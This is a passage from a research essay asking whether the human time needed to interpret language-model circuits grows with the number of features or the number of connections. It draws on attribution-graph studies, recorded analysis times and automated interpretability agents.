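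Omitting steps is riskier when the aim is to show that a model is safe, because an analyst looking for deception doesn't know in advance which steps are unimportant. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their methods found no problem in a model, this would be only very modest evidence of safety, because they might well have missed the relevant computation. The premise is close to true for safety work of this kind, but false for most published case studies, which set out to explain one interesting mechanism.

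### Is each step an edge?

An edge is often only part of a step, as the arithmetic in Ameisen and colleagues shows. A feature in an attribution graph adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a feature that reads two numbers directly is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its totals for these two sums add up to the same amount as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same four contributions appear in both pairs. The feature must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5, so no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers.

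Ameisen and colleagues found that a model doing addition uses an intermediate stage of "lookup table" features. One such feature responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and feeds later features for sums ending in 5. An analyst has to consider a lookup feature's inputs together, since neither the 6 nor the 9 explains it alone. It therefore seems more natural to count one step per feature, and treat the incoming edges as details of that step, than to count one step per edge. Effort could then rise with the number of edges, but less than proportionally.

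A single edge can also represent several steps. In the Aunt Sally example, an analyst has to read the query–key terms behind the edge to learn how the model found the right name. The number of edges can therefore be higher or lower than the number of steps.

### Do larger models have more edges per feature?

The Pythia circuits had between 5 and 9 edges per head or MLP at every size, with no sign of a rise. The best evidence for a rise comes from the largest dictionaries that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The edge counts below are the earlier estimates for a ten-token prompt before pruning, and they assume 17 layers of features in both models.

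| Quantity | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 10 million | 30 million | 3 times |
| Active features per token (L0) | 88 | 235 | 2.7 times |
| Edges between features | 200,000 | 1.4 million | 7.1 times |
| Edges per active feature | 230 | 610 | 2.7 times |

Suppose an analyst needs two hours for a graph from the 18-layer model. If time is proportional to the number of active features, the same prompt on Haiku takes a little over five hours, and if it is proportional to the number of edges, it takes about 14. Scaling up by the same factors again would give a dictionary of 90 million features, about 630 active features per token and 10 million edges. The analysis would then take about 14 hours based on features and about 100 hours based on edges.

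The comparison is weak evidence that larger models have denser connections, because the researchers tuned L0. For Haiku, their tuning made L0 fall as the dictionaries got larger, so the larger ones produced graphs with fewer edges. The sevenfold growth appears only between the two models, whose dictionaries also differ in other ways. Haiku's largest dictionary was trained on about 16 billion tokens, including text from the model's fine-tuning, while the 18-layer model's was trained on about 3 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining text.

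Haiku's dictionary also has almost twice the error of the 18-layer model's, and a fair comparison would match the errors. To match them at the rates that Zhuo and colleagues measured on Qwen3-8B, Haiku would need either about 100 times as many active features or a dictionary about 44 times as large. The extra active features would multiply the edges in each graph by about 11,000. The larger dictionary would leave the edges unchanged but bring the number of features to label to 1.3 billion. These rates probably don't hold over such a wide range, but whether features or edges grow faster would still depend on how researchers improved the dictionary.

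### Can analysts explain edges in batches?

Lindsey and colleagues report that the overall picture in a graph is usually clear within one to two hours. In that time, an analyst would have at most 0.7 seconds for each edge of a pruned graph with 300 nodes and 10,000 edges, so analysts must be ignoring most edges or handling them in groups.

Some groups are easy to see. Lindsey and colleagues often found the same feature active on several neighbouring tokens, usually with similar incoming and outgoing edges, so one explanation covers all the copies. Merging features into supernodes also lets one explanation cover several features. If six features each connect to the same five later features, that makes 30 edges, but the analyst may need only one sentence to describe them.

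Repeated wiring patterns could further reduce the effort of analyzing edges. In network motif analysis, a technique from biology, researchers look for small patterns of connections that occur more often in a network than in comparable random networks. One such pattern is the feedforward loop, in which A affects C directly and also through B. Lindsey and colleagues point out one in the Dallas example, where the "Texas" features promote the answer "Austin" both directly and through "say Austin" features. They call it a coherent feedforward loop, meaning that both routes push in the same direction, and note that it is common in biological systems. An analyst who knows the pattern can treat its three edges as one mechanism.

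But an analyst who recognises the pattern still doesn't know what the features represent, or whether the direct route matters more than the indirect one. Loops also overlap, so they can outnumber the edges. If ten features sit in ten different layers and each one affects every later one, they have 45 edges but 120 feedforward loops. Motif analysis therefore saves time only if it helps the analyst merge or dismiss parts of the graph.

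Grouping is supposed to simplify the connections in a circuit, but a good grouping requires information about those connections, as well as about what each unit responds to. Arora and colleagues sorted the neurons in circuits for state-capital questions into 64 groups. With standard clustering methods, between 10% and 23% of the pairs within groups had entirely opposite effects on the outputs. An analyst who treated such a group as a unit would miss this. Arora and colleagues reduced the share to almost zero by requiring neurons in a group to have both similar inputs and similar effects, which a computer can check quickly.

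A group of features that works for one prompt may also fail on the next. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to text about law and government in Texas. That detail doesn't matter for a question about the state capital, but it might for a question about a Texas court. Explaining edges in batches therefore reduces the effort of explaining each graph more than the effort of explaining the whole model.

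### What people have recorded

Early circuit studies are hard to compare with recent ones. According to Ameisen and colleagues, early work was largely manual and required a specific hypothesis and custom tests for each circuit. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) write in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that such studies typically took several researchers and substantial time. They list 18 heads in six groups for the 2022 circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John, while the original paper counts more than two dozen heads. The 2023 greater-than circuit, which completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", has eight heads and four MLPs.

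Also in 2023, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at DeepMind used similar techniques to study how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, chooses the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. The techniques for finding important components still worked at that size and identified a small set of heads and MLPs. Working out what the heads respond to was harder. The team's explanation fitted ordinary questions, but only partly fitted questions with randomized answer labels. In this case, the difficulty came from describing a few units fully rather than from the number of units.

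The table sets the early circuits beside more recent records of human time. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Study | Model | Unit | Nodes | Edges | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, 2022 | GPT-2 small | Heads | 18 | — | Several researchers |
| Greater-than, 2023 | GPT-2 small | Heads and MLPs | 12 | At least 68 | Several researchers |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features | Hundreds | Thousands or more | A few hours per prompt |
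| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features | Hundreds | Thousands or more | 1–2 hours, plus validation |
| Gao and colleagues, closing strings | Weight-sparse | Neurons and channels | 12 | 9 | About a day |
| Gao and colleagues, counting brackets | Weight-sparse | Neurons and channels | 7 | 4 | About a day |
| Gao and colleagues, variable type | Weight-sparse | Channels | 7 | — | About a day |

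Neither count predicts how long the analysis takes. An eight-hour day comes to 53 minutes per edge for the string circuit and two hours per edge for the bracket circuit, roughly 4,000 to 10,000 times the 0.7 seconds per edge for the Haiku graph. The gap is smaller for nodes, but the sparse circuits still took 40 to 69 minutes per node, at least 100 times the graph's 24 seconds.

Much of the difference comes from different standards of proof. Lindsey and colleagues report one to two hours for reading the graph, and they say that validation can take longer. Gao and colleagues include validation in their researcher-day, part of which they spent removing unnecessary nodes by hand and testing their description of each node by changing its activity. For the bracket circuit, they merged some redundant parts and left out 59 other channels and neurons, which together have 1,217 edges. The final diagram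 has four edges partly because of these choices.

If each edge took as long to analyze as an edge in the sparse circuits, a 10,000-edge graph would take between four and ten working years. This is surely an overestimate, because much of the day spent on each sparse circuit would have been needed however many edges it had. But it gives some idea of how much more work a complete account of a graph takes than a useful sketch.

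The records also leave out failures. Lindsey and colleagues succeeded on only about one prompt in four, so if the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, each success took four to eight hours, including the failures. Gao and colleagues chose their three circuits because they seemed simple, so a typical circuit in the same models would probably take longer than a day.

Skill and earlier work make the recent times look shorter. Lindsey and colleagues say that key mechanisms can stand out in under ten minutes "to a trained eye". They also warn that their interface takes some time to learn, and count it among their most important contributions. Before anyone could read a graph in an hour, the team had to train the dictionary and build the software. Researchers in 2022 did much of the equivalent work while analyzing a single circuit. The apparent drop from a research project to an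 afternoon therefore reflects better tools and experienced analysts, and is weak evidence about whether time follows the number of features or the number of edges.

### Is labelling the real bottleneck?

Some evidence suggests that analysts struggle more with the features than with the connections. Addition is the best test case because researchers can check a feature against every sum. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found many mistakes in the labels they had based on ordinary text, including one for a 6-and-9 feature that they had thought was about sums ending in 5. They also had trouble telling apart features that track rough size at different scales. Some features seemed to respond to only a few numbers, and the team couldn't tell whether this was true or whether those numbers were just common in the text. They ask how much worse the errors must be for dozens of slightly different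 features related to refusing requests, which can't be checked completely.

Edges can't make up for wrong node labels in a graph. If an analyst believes that the 6-and-9 feature already represents the sum, the edge from it to a "sum ends in 5" feature looks redundant, and the analyst will miss the step in which the model does the arithmetic. Gao and colleagues have a related suspicion, that a lack of good basic units is holding back automated interpretability.

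But the same mistake also shows how labels depend on connections. The incorrect label confused a feature's inputs (a 6 and a 9) with its effect (an answer ending in 5), and an analyst can separate the two by looking at the edges into and out of the feature. The team examined the fixed weights between addition features and found that features for outputs ending in 5 receive input from the "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features. Time spent reading those weights goes toward both labelling and connections. Ameisen and colleagues also found that imperfect labels were good enough to reveal significant structure in their graphs.

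Labelling may be easier to automate. Arora and colleagues compared labels from language models with labels from a human expert for eight groups of neurons in the Dallas circuit. A second model read each label and predicted how strongly the group would respond to each word, or how it would change each possible output. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual values, so 1 is perfect. For responses to words, the human labels averaged 0.78 and the automatic ones 0.77. For effects on outputs, the human labels averaged 0.65 and the automatic ones 0.81. The automatic labels had an advantage, since the researchers kept the best of 20 attempts for each group. If labelling can generally be automated like this, people will spend a larger share of their time on connections, even if connections are no harder to understand than before.

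### One circuit in two sets of units

The counts for the greater-than circuit depend heavily on the choice of unit. The circuit has 12 nodes when the units are attention heads and MLPs. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes the same behaviour in the same model, GPT-2 small, using features from a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder has 589,824 features, of which an average of 79 are active per token.

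The Goodfire team built an attribution graph of GPT-2 small for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For each of the ten most likely outputs, they took the 16 features with the strongest direct edges, for a total of 160 before removing duplicates. If all 160 were different and spread evenly over the model's 12 layers, there would be about 11,700 possible connections between them. The model computes the answer the same way whichever units researchers choose, but using features gives more than ten times as many nodes as using heads and MLPs.

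The features also divide the task differently. One promotes years above about 15 and strongly suppresses earlier ones, much as the original account of the circuit would suggest. Another affects the output only when the starting year is between 6 and 14, and then promotes years from about 10 to 30. A third has an effect only when the starting year is 11. Goodfire suspects that many similar narrow features would appear for other starting years. If so, explaining the whole task would require examining far more than 160 features. An explanation in terms of heads and MLPs covers every starting year, but it leaves more unexplained inside each unit.

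One feature is especially hard to label. It promotes even years and suppresses odd ones when the starting year is odd. In ordinary text, it responds most strongly just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "pros and cons". Someone who saw only the text examples would probably label it "opposites" and not expect it in a circuit about dates.

Goodfire found these features without the "labor-intensive" experiments of the original study. Software produced the extra nodes, so they didn't necessarily require more human work. But the analysis covers only features at the last token and their direct effects on the output. It doesn't explain the connections between features, so it can't show whether tracing them would have cancelled out the work saved.

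### What AI agents do to the cost

Automated systems now do some of this work, and what determines their workload depends on how their designers divide the task. Haklay and colleagues built an agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, that receives a known circuit and examines one head or MLP at a time. It proposes three to five hypotheses and chooses experiments to test them. On average, it made 14.2 tool calls per component. At that rate, a circuit of 8 heads takes about 110 calls, and one of 64 heads takes about 910. The agent then groups the components by comparing their written descriptions, without further experiments.

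Its cost therefore grows with the number of nodes, because it never examines the edges separately, and the same is true of Patel and colleagues' system. The main question is then how good such explanations are.

On six published circuits, the agent's explanations were competitive with those of human experts, though they usually didn't match them perfectly. A simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one attempt did about as well. Haklay and colleagues found that Claude had memorised the indirect-object circuit, including the positions of individual heads. To check how much this mattered, they mixed random noise into the experimental results. Performance dropped sharply once noise made up more than about 70% of the results, so the agent wasn't relying on memory alone. But agreement with a published explanation is weak evidence that an agent could explain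 a circuit nobody has studied.

Published explanations are not always reliable standards either. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. Checking 150 passages takes longer than labeling the head after a few examples and gives a less tidy answer, even though the circuit has the same number of nodes and edges.

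The system of Arora and colleagues automates the steps from finding the circuit to describing groups of neurons, though people still set the number of groups by hand. The researchers used it on a prompt to which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave dangerous advice about taking pills 28% of the time. When they switched off one group of 13 neurons, which the system had labelled as a safety response to the word "pills", the rate rose to 88%. The result suggests that describing the groups, without a full account of the edges, may be enough to find what prevents a harmful answer.

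Computing takes little time compared with the researcher's work. The system that Birardi and Paulo built to group features takes 14 to 24 minutes per circuit, including building the graph, on a single Nvidia L4, a fairly small data-centre chip.

Other agents search for the circuit instead of explaining it. *MechRL* (2026) trains one by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a score. The trained agent needs about 2,500 runs of the model to find a circuit for one behaviour, while ACDC, which tests connections one by one, needs several thousand to nearly 20,000. However, the agent needs about 40,000 further runs to adapt to each behaviour it wasn't trained on, which is more than ACDC needs. ACDC also found the smallest accurate circuit on nine of the ten behaviours, often several times smaller than the agent's. If people then have to read the circuit, a search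 that saves computing time but returns more connections could increase the total effort.

### Has anyone tested the hypothesis directly?

None of the recorded times comes from a direct test of whether effort follows features or connections. Such a test would time the same analysts on graphs with the same number of features but different numbers of edges. It would also require the same standard of explanation each time, such as predicting the results of interventions the analysts hadn't seen.

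Researchers usually assume an answer to this question. Gao and colleagues use the number of edges in a circuit as their main measure of interpretability, but acknowledge that small circuits don't fully capture what people mean by interpretability. Ameisen and colleagues use average path length as a measure of complexity because shorter paths are intuitively easier to understand.

Researchers could test this directly with the Jacobian penalty of Farnik and colleagues, which changes the strength of connections while keeping the number of active features fixed. They could use it to prepare pairs of graphs that differ mainly in their edges. Suppose analysts took 60 minutes on a graph with 50 features and 100 edges, and 75 minutes on one with 50 features and 400 edges. The extra 300 edges would account for 15 minutes, or 3 seconds each, leaving 66 seconds per feature. At those rates, a graph with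 300 features and 10,000 edges would take 5.5 hours for the features and 8.3 hours for the edges.

One such experiment would estimate a and b for only one model. To find out whether connections are a separate scaling variable, researchers would have to repeat it on models of several sizes, with dictionaries of matched accuracy, and check whether k or b rises with model size.
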